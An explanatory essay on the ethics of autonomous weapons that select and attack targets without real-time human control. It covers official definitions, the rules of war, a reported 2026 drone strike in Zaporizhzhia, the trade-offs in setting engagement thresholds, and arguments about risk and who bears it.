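# The Ethics of AI Weapons That Act Without Real-Time Human Control

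## What is a weapon that acts without real-time human control?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it knows what kind of target it will attack and roughly where, but not which particular vehicle, building or person it will hit, or exactly when. Navies have used such weapons for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. More recently, engineers have put the same capacity into small drones that carry a camera and a cheap computer. According to Ukrainian investigators, one such drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

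The ethical debate is about letting a machine select a target and attack it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, calls these two tasks the "critical functions" of a weapon in *Expert Meeting* (2021). Other kinds of automation, such as an autopilot, do not raise comparable concerns. Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that a machine with no fear and no need to protect itself could kill fewer people by mistake. Critics answer that when it does kill by mistake, there may be nobody to fairly blame. Some of them also think that a person killed by a machine is wronged even if the machine hit exactly the right target. Both sides are arguing about the loss of real-time human control, meaning a person's ability to approve, change or stop an individual attack while it is under way. This is easy to confuse with the loss of all human control,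 but the difference is important to the debate.

### Two official definitions

The US Department of Defense directive that governs American work on these weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies the term to any weapon that, after activation, can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses almost the same words, and explains "engage" as applying force. The two bodies explain "select" differently.

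The Department defines an autonomous weapon by contrast with a semi-autonomous one, which engages only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. A specific target group has to be a discrete set of things, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a model of tank. If an officer fires a missile at the four tanks by a bridge, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself in the last seconds. If the officer sends the same missile to a valley to attack any tanks of a certain model it finds, it is autonomous. The Department counts "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous as long as the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on.

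The ICRC instead defines these weapons by how they work. After activation, sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radar emissions. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, a general description of the objects or people it is to attack, and attacks if they match. When matching is a matter of degree, as with image-recognition software, the weapon attacks only if its confidence in the match reaches a set level, called the engagement threshold. Because the user has approved only a general description, on the ICRC's account they cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike. The mechanism can be crude and need not involve artificial intelligence.

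The two definitions agree on most weapons. Neither covers a weapon that is automatic only in its navigation, or only in homing on a target that a person has already chosen. The ICRC also excludes decision-support software, which recommends targets to people who then decide. The clearest disagreement is over mines. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the Department leaves them outside the scope of its directive, although they seem to fit the wording of its glossary. The wider definition is more useful for moral purposes, because a mine kills somebody whom no person selected, and if that is troubling in a drone, it should also be troubling in a mine.

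On the wider definition, weapons that fire unaided are an old and familiar part of war:

- Naval close-in guns, such as the American Phalanx, track incoming missiles by radar and fire at them in the last seconds before impact.
- Air-defence batteries, such as the Patriot, have an automatic mode that launches interceptors at aircraft or missiles matching set criteria.
- Radar-hunting munitions, such as the Israeli Harpy, circle over an area and dive on a radar whose emissions match a stored type.
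- Mines explode when a person, vehicle or ship sets off the trigger, sometimes years after the people who laid them have gone.

How militaries have used these systems matters as much as what the systems can do. An earlier edition of the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) observed that militaries generally aim autonomous weapons at missiles, radars and warships. They mostly use them where there are no civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out, and a human operator who can intervene watches almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception, and the ICRC calls their humanitarian consequences unacceptable. A ship's gun may have a good record on the open sea, but that is weak evidence about a drone over a city, because there was hardly anybody at sea to hit by mistake.

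### The loop, and the stages of control

Military writers describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it and firing. Consider a warship's gun that shoots down missiles. If an officer must press a button each time before it fires, the officer is in the loop. If the gun fires by itself but an officer is watching and can halt it, the officer is on the loop. If an officer has switched the gun to automatic and no one can halt it after that, humans are out of the loop.

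Both the Department and the ICRC count a weapon with an on-the-loop supervisor as autonomous, because it selects and attacks targets without waiting for human approval. The Department calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, and its definition requires that operators be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon can therefore be autonomous while a person keeps some real-time control over it. The dispute over "meaningful human control" is partly about how much this supervision is worth. That standard requires people to keep enough understanding of an attack, and enough influence over it, for the attack to count as their own act. A person's position relative to the loop can also change during a mission. If jamming cuts a drone's radio link and its software lets it carry on, a pilot who was on the loop at take-off is then out of the loop.

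An out-of-the-loop weapon is unusual because people give up both the power to recall the attack and the choice of the particular thing attacked. Being unable to recall an attack is not enough to make a weapon autonomous. An artillery crew cannot call back a shell, but nobody describes a shell as autonomous, and the crew chooses where it will land.

Even when nobody can control a weapon during an attack, people have two earlier chances to control what happens. At the design stage, they write or train the target profile, set the engagement threshold, test the system, and decide whether it will shut itself down after a fixed time. At activation, a commander decides whether to use the weapon at all, over what area, for how long, and against which profile. The Department of Defense's directive relies on control at both of these stages and during the attack. It requires realistic testing, and it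 requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions or, if it can't, to break off or ask an operator for further input. A drone with no radio can break off but can't contact an operator.

The risk to civilians can depend heavily on the area and duration a commander chooses when activating the weapon. In a hypothetical district, one civilian vehicle resembling the target profile crosses each square kilometre every hour, the drone sees everything in its area, and its software wrongly matches one such vehicle in a hundred. A commander who releases the drone over 2 square kilometres for half an hour exposes 2 × 0.5 = 1 civilian vehicle to it, and should expect 0.01 wrongful matches. A commander who releases an identical drone over 10 square kilometres for three hours exposes 10 × 3 = 30 vehicles, and should expect 0.3. No operator is connected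 in either case, yet the second commander has accepted thirty times the risk. A higher engagement threshold, which is chosen at the design stage, would lower both figures but also let more real targets go.

However careful it is, this earlier control works on classes of object and on probabilities, so it cannot respond to the school bus that turns into the road after launch. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on how militaries might put limits on these weapons into practice, argues that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control in use. This seems right, but the example of the two commanders above is a reason to think the earlier stages still matter.

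### The rules of war, and who can follow them

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. Three of its rules come up often in the ethical debate because each also expresses a moral idea that people hold independently of the law.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians. A target profile can describe objects that are military by nature, such as warships, fairly well. Other objects become military through use, such as a house turned into a headquarters, and the ICRC argues that the signs of such use depend too much on context for a general profile to capture. People are even harder to profile, because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight immediately stops being a lawful target, although the soldier's uniform and body outline stay the same.

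The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Blowing up an ammunition truck on an empty road raises no problem under this rule, but blowing up the same truck beside a crowded market may well be forbidden. No formula determines where an attack becomes disproportionate, so someone has to weigh civilian lives against military advantage.

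The law also requires precautions in attack. Those who plan an attack must do what they feasibly can to verify the target, choose the means and timing that will do civilians least harm, and call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is protected. The last duty is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody can contact. The ICRC's answer is that commanders must satisfy themselves beforehand that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any point while it is active, would be lawful. This strict requirement is manageable for a gun that fires at missiles over open water, but very nearly impossible to meet for a drone hunting people in a town.

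Satisfying these rules does not settle the moral question, and the ICRC treats the ethical concerns as additional to the legal ones. The rules do presuppose someone capable of following them, which introduces the idea of a moral agent, a being that can understand moral reasons, act on them and be blamed for failing to. A commander is a moral agent, but a mine is not. Saying that an autonomous weapon "selects" a target need only mean that its sensor readings matched a target profile, not that the machine understood what it was doing.

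Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty on these weapons, and the ICRC both start from the idea that the machine is not an agent, but they disagree about what this means for responsibility. Stop Killer Robots argues that machines do not understand context or consequences, and that without such understanding moral responsibility is lost. The ICRC holds that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, whatever the makers may say about machine decisions, so those humans remain accountable.

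### The strike on Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian drone that looks much like a model aeroplane, flew into Zaporizhzhia in south-eastern Ukraine and headed for a petrol station. It failed to find its way round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run, and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the men as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

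Public knowledge of the drone's guidance comes from Ukrainian military officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. Kramer (2026), the New York Times's Kyiv bureau chief, published their findings seven weeks after the attack in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The sources are officials of a country at war describing their enemy's weapon. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

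The investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of others that had struck the city. The drones carried video cameras but no antennas through which an operator could have reached them. The fatal one had been flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals, according to *NYT* (2026), a summary of the case by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. Inside the drones were Jetson Orin modules, minicomputers that the American chip company Nvidia sells to students and developers for a few hundred dollars. The data was unencrypted, so the investigators could look at the terrain images that kept the drone on course and at code which, they said, showed the kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

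No single finding proves that the drone was operating without a pilot. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that the Nvidia module was the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But the same module has turned up in other Russian weapons, and such a computer could equally be used in a more familiar system, in which a remote pilot picks the target and software takes over for the last stretch. The missing antenna counts against that explanation, since a pilot has to see the target to pick it. A drone that simply flies to preset coordinates, as many do in this war, might also lack an antenna, but it would not need code that recognises propane tanks. Together the findings make a fairly strong case, with two weaknesses. Some drones in Ukraine run on fibre-optic cable and need no antenna, so a missing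 antenna alone does not rule out a pilot. And although Ukrainian officials showed reporters two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

If the investigators are right, people chose the petrol station, programmed the drone to fly to it, and trained the software to look for propane tanks. They left the drone to pick the exact object to hit once it was close, and the officials think it had most likely picked the tanks. In that case, no person or program selected the wall or the three people who died beside it.

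A petrol station is ordinarily a civilian object, and local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If the strike broke the rule of distinction, the people who aimed the drone broke it before take-off. A pilot with a live connection to the drone might have seen the wall or Bubynets and turned away, but might also have steered around the building into the tanks and killed more people than the drone did.

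The case is also close to the edge of the definitions. The better reading is that the tanks were the target. The operators had specified them only as a type of object, and the Department of Defense expressly does not count specifying a type as selecting a target. But someone could argue that the target was the station, which a human had selected, and that the drone merely homed in on it. That would make the drone semi-autonomous in the Department's terms.

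The Ukrainians who studied the drone also disagree about whether to say it made decisions, though not about what it did. "Machines are making decisions to strike," said Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the same drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

Ukraine has also tested such weapons. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in an interview with Kramer (2026), *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that a drone that chooses its targets with no radio link to a pilot had flown in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but was not in mass production. A Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, has claimed that ten drones with their communications cut killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar in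 about mid-2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Kyiv has not confirmed this, and such an attack would contradict its official policy.

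## Why can the moral question not be left to engineers?

Engineers could probably fix the fault that sent the Zaporizhzhia drone into a wall, but if the drone had reached the propane tanks, it might well have killed more people.

That case is extreme, because the people who launched the drone had apparently chosen a civilian target. But a weapon can also work well and act wrongly when its users mean to obey the laws of war. The philosopher Vincent Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) separates technical problems, which concern how to reach an outcome people already want, from ethical ones, where people do not readily know what is right. Getting a drone to recognise a tank in fog is a technical problem, but deciding how certain the identification must be before the drone fires is an ethical one, given that the target will sometimes be a tractor. It remains an ethical problem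 even though the answer becomes a number in the software that an engineer may enter.

### From a target to a kind of target

The British Brimstone missile, which aircraft fire at vehicles on the ground, can work with or without a person choosing the vehicle. *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017) describes its two modes. In one, a person marks a vehicle with a laser and the missile flies to it. In the other, the crew load the missile with data on armoured vehicles and the limits of an area, and it searches that area for a match. Crews choose the mode based on what they know about the scene, including whether civilians or friendly troops are nearby.

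A person guiding a missile with a laser can ask whether a particular vehicle is a lawful target, who is standing next to it, and whether destroying it now is worth the risk. A person launching a missile that searches for its own target has to predict whether it would be right to destroy any armoured vehicle of a given type, anywhere in the area, at any moment until the search ends, and has to commit to that prediction before knowing which vehicle the missile will hit or who will be nearby.

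It is sometimes easy to forecast whether a weapon's target will be lawful. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that weapons for use against equipment can often rely on very distinct markers of a particular platform, and that some of these targets, such as incoming missiles, have nobody inside. An incoming missile is a threat wherever it appears. But if an army requisitions a civilian lorry to take soldiers to the front, the ICRC notes, the lorry is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. An hour later it may be carrying a family, with its shape and engine heat unchanged. With people, even motive can matter, and no sensor measures that. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy may be a lawful target while doing so, but one who steals them for personal gain is not.

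*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) concludes that regulators should examine how potential targets are classified as well as the weapon's results, because the gains in precision that supporters promise are possible only if somebody has first sorted those targets into classes.

The most obvious problem with judging an attack early is that the user cannot consider changes after launch, such as families returning to a village, a unit surrendering or a ceasefire beginning. The ICRC treats each attack by an autonomous weapon as starting at activation, because that is the last point at which a human can assess it. This seems morally right too, since a commander who could have foreseen that civilians would arrive cannot excuse the attack by saying the road was empty at launch. Engineers can reduce the problem with a timer, or with software that breaks off the attack when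 it detects a crowd. But these features respond only to the kinds of changes that somebody anticipated, and in the ICRC's view they do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions.

Even a navy that knows a war is over may be unable to send a signal to its own weapons. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) asks how an operator could regain control of an autonomous submarine on the high seas.

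Autonomous weapons also remove the possibility of mercy or refusal. A sniper who sees an enemy soldier washing in a stream may lawfully shoot, but can also decide not to. Leveringhaus observes that soldiers have often held their fire even under orders, out of pity or for other reasons, whereas an autonomous weapon that has selected a target will carry out its programming. He does not think that soldiers owe enemy combatants this mercy, so he accepts that saving enough lives could outweigh its loss. The loss raises the standard that these weapons have to meet but does not rule them out.

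A defender of autonomous weapons could add that soldiers who are free to spare people are also free to kill out of rage, and that a machine does neither. That is a fair reply about mercy, but it is weaker about refusal, because soldiers who can refuse also protect people from wicked orders. An officer who wants to shoot prisoners needs soldiers willing to do it. With an autonomous weapon, the officer may need only a technician to load the target profile and someone to launch the weapon. Either can still refuse, but fewer people are in a position to do so, and they may never see the people targeted.

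### What a mistake should count for

Somebody has to choose what kind of target the weapon may attack and how certain the identification must be before it does. Suppose a drone's sensors detect 1,000 objects, 50 of them military, and its makers offer two levels of certainty at which it can attack.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right strikes, out of 50 military objects | 45 (90%) | 35 (70%) |
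| Wrong strikes, out of 950 other objects | about 48 (5%) | about 5 (0.5%) |
| Share of all strikes that are right | 49% | 88% |

At the low threshold, more than half of the software's strikes hit the wrong thing, even though it classifies about 95% of the objects correctly. A drone that never fired would be about as accurate, because 95% of the objects are not military.

Moving from the high threshold to the low one adds 10 right strikes and about 43 wrong ones. With enough testing, engineers could measure those figures very precisely, but they would still not know whether the 10 are worth the 43. To decide that, someone has to make a moral judgment about how much the good of a right strike counts relative to the harm of a wrong one.

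The exchange rate leads to a simple rule. Let p be the probability that an object is military, B the benefit of striking it if it is, and H the harm of striking it if it is not. The expected benefit of a strike is p × B, and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. The strike does more good than harm on average only if

pB > (1 − p)H.

Adding pH to both sides gives p(H + B) > H, and so

p > H / (H + B).

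If a wrong strike is exactly as bad as a right strike is good, the weapon should fire whenever the object is more likely than not to be military. If a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a right strike is good, the probability that the object is military must exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. If it is a hundred times as bad, the probability must exceed about 0.99.

The reasoning comes from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies it to weapons that classify targets, and gives a separate value to each of four outcomes: striking a real target, striking something else, missing a real target, and correctly leaving something alone. B is the difference in value between hitting a real target and letting it go, so it includes any harm the target would go on to do if a strike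 were delayed or withheld. The four values are inputs to the model that no test result supplies, because they express somebody's assessment of how good or bad each outcome is, for example that mistaking a civilian for a target is very bad.

In the drone example, the choice of H changes the decision. The next table shows the benefit of one correct strike, set at 1, minus the harm of the wrong strikes.

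| Harm of one wrong strike | Low threshold | High threshold | Do not launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about +35 | +34 | 0 |
| 5 | −195 | +10 | 0 |
| 10 | −435 | −15 | 0 |

Three commanders could read the same test report, agree about everything the engineers measured, follow the rule correctly, and still make different decisions. One believes that each target is a launcher about to fire on a city, sets H at 0.2, and picks the low threshold. Another sets H at 5 and picks the high threshold. The third sets H at 10 and either doesn't use the drone or asks for a threshold higher than both.

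*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) suggests that a weapon could work out such weights for itself. The weapon would simulate scenarios that vary in proportionality and in force protection (a stand-in for military advantage), derive the weights, and then decide whether to fire. But the procedure's designer must choose which considerations to include and how to turn the simulations into weights. The designer therefore still sets the weights, but less directly and in a form that other people will find harder to check.

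### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not account for rights, so it permits almost anything if B is large enough. If a correct strike is worth four times the harm of a mistaken one, the required probability falls to 1/5, and the weapon may fire at an object that is four times as likely to be civilian as military. The law does not allow this. It presumes civilian status in cases of doubt, and no military advantage makes it lawful to aim at civilians. The ICRC goes further and holds that judgements about a person's status cannot be reduced to numerical values in a target profile.

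Many philosophers would also deny that a person's claim not to be attacked is just one more factor to weigh. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose putting rights and duties first and comparing consequences only where no right or duty applies. On this view, the formula could only help to choose between settings that are already permissible.

Yet someone who appeals to rights still has to set a threshold for how certain an attacker must be. If the right not to be attacked required complete certainty, nobody could ever fight permissibly, because soldiers are never certain. Rights can set a minimum that the threshold must not fall below, whatever the value of B, and engineers have no special authority on where that minimum lies.

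The formula also omits the people nearby whom a strike on a real target may kill. If every strike, right or wrong, does an extra harm C to bystanders, the condition becomes p > (H + C) / (H + B). With H at ten times B, a bystander harm of half of B raises the required probability from 0.91 to about 0.95. When C equals B, the threshold reaches 1 and no strike is worth making. C depends on where and when the weapon strikes, which the person activating it may not know. Even this version only compares average harm and benefit, while judging proportionality means deciding whether the harm is excessive, which is different from deciding whether it is larger than the benefit.

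Engineers can't supply p alone, because it depends on where the weapon is used. If the same drone, at its high threshold, is sent to a city where only 5 of every 1,000 objects are military, it will make three or four right strikes and about five wrong ones, so the share of right strikes drops from 88% to about 41%. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that the reliability of equipment depends as much on where an army uses it as on what it is, and gives the example of a rifle, which may jam more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest. An enemy can also change p by using decoys or hiding military equipment in ordinary vans. A careful commander would therefore want a margin of safety above the calculated threshold. The size of that margin depends on how much the commander minds being wrong about civilians, so setting it also requires the exchange rate.

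### Setting a tolerance for error in public

If somebody has to choose the number, it matters who does. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Müller and his fellow philosopher Thomas Simpson propose making this choice as societies do for bridges and medicines. On their account, every engineered system has a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that morality or the law requires of it. Setting this level means weighing the cost of building the system, its value, the expected losses from failure, and who will bear them. A bridge might have to carry vehicles of up to 5 tons for a hundred years. Engineers must then build to that standard, inspectors must check it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame, because making it stronger would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

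For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether they meet the standard. Suppose the standard for mefloquine, a malaria drug, is that no more than one patient in a thousand should hallucinate. Regulators can't judge the drug by one hallucinating patient, so they have to look at everyone who takes it. Simpson and Müller think the same can be true of weapons. They allow that it could be permissible to deploy a weapon that attacked, say, one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. The drone in the example above would fall far short of that standard, since it makes one wrong strike for every seven right ones at its high threshold. They also hold that no one would be blameworthy for deaths within a permitted error rate, but that is a separate and much-disputed claim.

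The obvious difficulty with comparing the weapon to a bridge is consent. People choose to cross a bridge and benefit from it, but civilians in a country under attack have not agreed to the risk from the weapon. It also takes danger away from the attacker's soldiers while leaving those civilians exposed. Simpson and Müller raise this objection themselves. They imagine the world of *The Wind in the Willows* with cars that only Toads may drive, while the Rats, Moles and Badgers walk and get run over.

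Simpson and Müller reply that the objection uses the wrong baseline. Without autonomous weapons, the civilians would still face an attack by an all-human force, which could also kill them wrongfully. If including autonomous weapons lowers that risk, the civilians gain, much as villagers in a flood-prone valley gain from a dam even though it could burst. Simpson and Müller require the risk to be both lower than it would be with an all-human force and as low as is technologically feasible. They do not allow an army to raise the risk to enemy civilians in order to protect its own soldiers. Whether any actual weapon meets these conditions depends on measured error rates.

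This is a good answer when both conditions hold, but the first depends on the attack happening anyway. Suppose each civilian in a town has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in an assault by soldiers, and a 1 in 2,000 chance in an assault by autonomous drones. If the assault is certain either way, the drones halve the risk. But if the army would have had only a one in four chance of attacking without drones, because it did not want to lose its own troops, and is certain to attack with them, the drones double the risk from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 2,000. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons might make war too likely, and call the objection serious, but their two conditions do not address it.

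The comparison can also obscure the fact that some civilians are made worse off. Simpson and Müller adopt the philosopher James Lenman's principle that anyone who imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it. Lenman imagines 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which reduces expected deaths to 20. Another reduces them to 11 but makes one million people five times as likely to die as before. Lenman's principle counts against the second policy despite its lower total, because those one million people have good reason to object.

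Autonomous weapons could easily produce the second pattern. One of Simpson and Müller's examples is a robot that targets the pick-up trucks on which Islamic State fighters mounted heavy guns. If a human force would kill 10 of a district's 10,000 civilians, with the risk spread evenly, each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. If robots would kill only 5, but all of them among the 500 people who drive pick-ups, the average risk halves while the drivers' risk rises tenfold, to 1 in 100. An attacker could not justify this to a farmer with a water pump in the back of his truck by citing the district's average. To respect the principle, r2 must be lower than r1 for each group that the target profile puts at special risk.

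Unlike a council that builds a dam above a village, a defence ministry that licenses autonomous weapons does not answer to the people it puts at risk. Those people are supposed to give hypothetical consent, meaning that they would agree if asked. Hypothetical consent can justify a risk, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient, but the surgeon is meant to be on the patient's side. Here the authority that estimates r1 and r2 is the one whose soldiers stand to benefit. Simpson and Müller say that governments in well-ordered societies have a duty to regulate these weapons, and that international organisations should hold badly ordered ones to account. Their own argument seems to call for outside scrutiny of both kinds of government.

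### Have weapons not always worked like this?

Someone could accept all of this and reply that soldiers have always killed people they did not individually choose. Leveringhaus gives the example of a mortar operator who fires a shell towards enemy positions. Who dies, if anyone, depends on who is there when it lands. In the Kosovo war, NATO pilots flew at 15,000 feet and released their bombs on coordinates they had been given, without seeing whom they hit. A cruise missile can be in the air long enough for the scene at its target to change, and a mine can explode years after it is laid. If it is wrong to separate the decision from its effect, then much of modern warfare is wrong, and it seems odd to object only to autonomous drones.

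Leveringhaus accepts part of this, since the loss of any chance to reconsider is a reason to be more troubled by some established weapons than people usually are. He also notes that even a high-flying pilot has to decide whether to press the button over the target, whereas nobody makes that decision once an out-of-the-loop weapon is on its way. This separates out-of-the-loop weapons from bombers more clearly than from cruise missiles, which may also be impossible to recall. But the planners of a cruise missile strike choose a particular building. They can study it, watch who goes in and out, and pick an hour when it is likely to be empty, which nobody can do when the weapon has yet to find its target.

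Mines are a closer match, because the people who lay them do not know who will set them off or when. But they are a weak precedent for the objection, because governments have never treated them as ordinary weapons. The ICRC traces the restrictions back to 1907, when states agreed on rules for naval contact mines, including that they be designed to become harmless once their users lost control of them. States added rules on landmines in 1980 and tougher ones in 1996, which required measures such as fencing and monitoring and limited how long some mines could stay active. In 1997, a large majority of states decided that these rules were inadequate for mines triggered by people and banned those mines.

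Because a mine stays where it is, people can map it and fence it off, which partly makes up for its inability to tell a soldier from a child. A drone that searches for its target is much harder to fence off. It is also far better than a mine at telling things apart, so a commander may send it into streets where no one would think of laying mines. Leveringhaus mentions the hypothesis that precision weapons have already made armies reckless because they trust the technology. If a new drone makes half as many mistakes per flight as the old one, but commanders send it over towns three times as often, it will kill one and a half times as many people by mistake.

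Setting an explicit threshold is also fairly new. A soldier has some sense of how sure to be before shooting, but it varies with the person and the day, and hardly anyone writes it down. Software that scores its matches needs a definite number before launch, and the same number may go into thousands of drones. A bad number is therefore worse than one soldier's bad judgement. But a government can publish the number, and people can argue about it and change it before the weapon has killed anyone.

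How much of this applies depends on the weapon and where it operates. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that objections to one type of military system often do not apply to another, and that whether using a system is permissible usually depends more on the context and limits of its use than on the system itself.

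## Do such weapons kill fewer people who should not be killed?

Simpson and Müller would permit an autonomous weapon only if it put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would. As of the end of 2026, no public data could show whether any weapon meets that condition. Armies and manufacturers have published impressive figures for how often a guided drone reaches the target a person chose. They have not published how often the software chooses the wrong target, which matters more for civilians.

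### Who gains and who pays

Supporters of autonomous weapons say that a machine doesn't get frightened, angry or tired, can be more precise than a person, and can go into danger in a soldier's place. Different people receive these benefits and bear the burdens that come with them.

| | Possible gain | Possible burden |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own soldiers | Fewer of them have to go near the enemy | The weapon may mistake them for the enemy |
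| Enemy soldiers | Less cruelty from angry or frightened attackers | More attacks reach them, and nobody is there to spare them |
| Civilians | Fewer deaths from stray or panicked fire | Deaths from wrong matches, and from attacks that an army would not have risked its soldiers on |
| Operators | Distance from danger, and perhaps from the act of killing | Guilt over deaths they caused but did not choose |

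The benefit to the attacker's own soldiers is the easiest to believe. When the United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran in April 2026, it sent 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to rescue the two crew members, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. No rescue would have been needed if the aircraft had been uncrewed. But the same is true of a remotely piloted aircraft, so most of this benefit comes from taking people out of the vehicle, and a military can get it while people still decide whether to attack.

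Autonomy could protect the people who fly drones from the ground, whom the enemy also targets. According to CSIS, a single small attack drone needs three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Software might do some of their work. But the philosopher Nathan Wood expects autonomy to require more people overall. In *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, he points out that a robotic rifleman would need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and someone to keep it loaded. An army would probably move people further from the front rather than do without them.

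The effect on operators is much less certain. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the damage to people's consciences when they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Unlike post-traumatic stress disorder, which centres on fear, it involves guilt, shame and loss of trust, and sometimes self-harm. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) discusses the common suggestion that autonomous weapons would reduce moral injury. Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology, thinks that fewer soldiers would "presumably" suffer it if machines did the killing. Massimiliano Cappuccio and two co-authors go further and treat the prospect of sparing soldiers this harm as a moral reason to deploy the weapons.

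Alexander, a US Navy officer, doubts that operators would feel so detached. A company commander who sends marines into a village does not control what each of them does there, but still feels responsible if one of them murders somebody. An operator may feel the same about a drone. Luck makes this burden worse, because two operators can take equal care and launch identical drones, yet one drone destroys an ammunition truck and the other kills a family. The second operator will have to live with those deaths despite having acted just as the first did.

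Alexander presents this as theory and acknowledges that there is hardly any research on the people who would use these weapons, so nobody knows whether moral injury would rise or fall. Even Scharre is uneasy about relieving soldiers of it, and writes that "someone should bear the moral burden of war". An operator's peace of mind would be a poor reason to expose civilians to more danger, so the argument depends on what happens to civilians.

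### Arkin and the low bar

The best-known argument that autonomous weapons would benefit civilians comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. He argued in the late 2000s that a machine does not have to be perfect, only better behaved than human soldiers, and that this is a low standard.

Much of his evidence came from a 2006 survey by a US Army mental health team of more than 1,700 American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About one in ten said they had mistreated civilians by needlessly hitting or kicking somebody or damaging property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Respondents with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have mistreated civilians as those with low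 levels.

Arkin added that people under stress see what they expect to see. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew were expecting an attack, and some of them reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's system recorded it climbing. A machine would not have been afraid, and since it has no life to protect, it could wait for better evidence before firing, whereas a soldier might feel compelled to shoot first.

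The survey is good evidence that soldiers often fall short, but it can't fully support Arkin's conclusion. It records what one country's troops said about their attitudes and conduct in one year of an especially bitter war, and it doesn't count wrongful killings. Most importantly, it has no data on machines. Arkin hoped that software could hold a weapon to the laws of war, but nobody had built such a weapon when he compared it with real soldiers.

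Even so, the survey helps correct some objections. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues along these lines in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He disputes, among other things, the claim that machines can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. Soldiers who have both can still do terrible things. In May 2025, United Nations investigators concluded that Russian drone pilots in Kherson province had deliberately attacked civilians they could see on live video. Real-time human control did not protect those civilians, because the pilots wanted to kill them.

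Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) that a critic of autonomous weapons need not have faith in human goodness. They argue that the laws of war were written for people, with human abilities and failings in mind, and that a machine may not fit them even if people often break them. This is a fair point. Armies have long experience of soldiers who lose their tempers, and can respond with discipline, training and courts, none of which works on a drone that mistakes a stretcher party for a mortar team. But if the machine made far fewer such mistakes than soldiers, it would be hard to tell the survivors that it was unsuitable because the laws were written for people.

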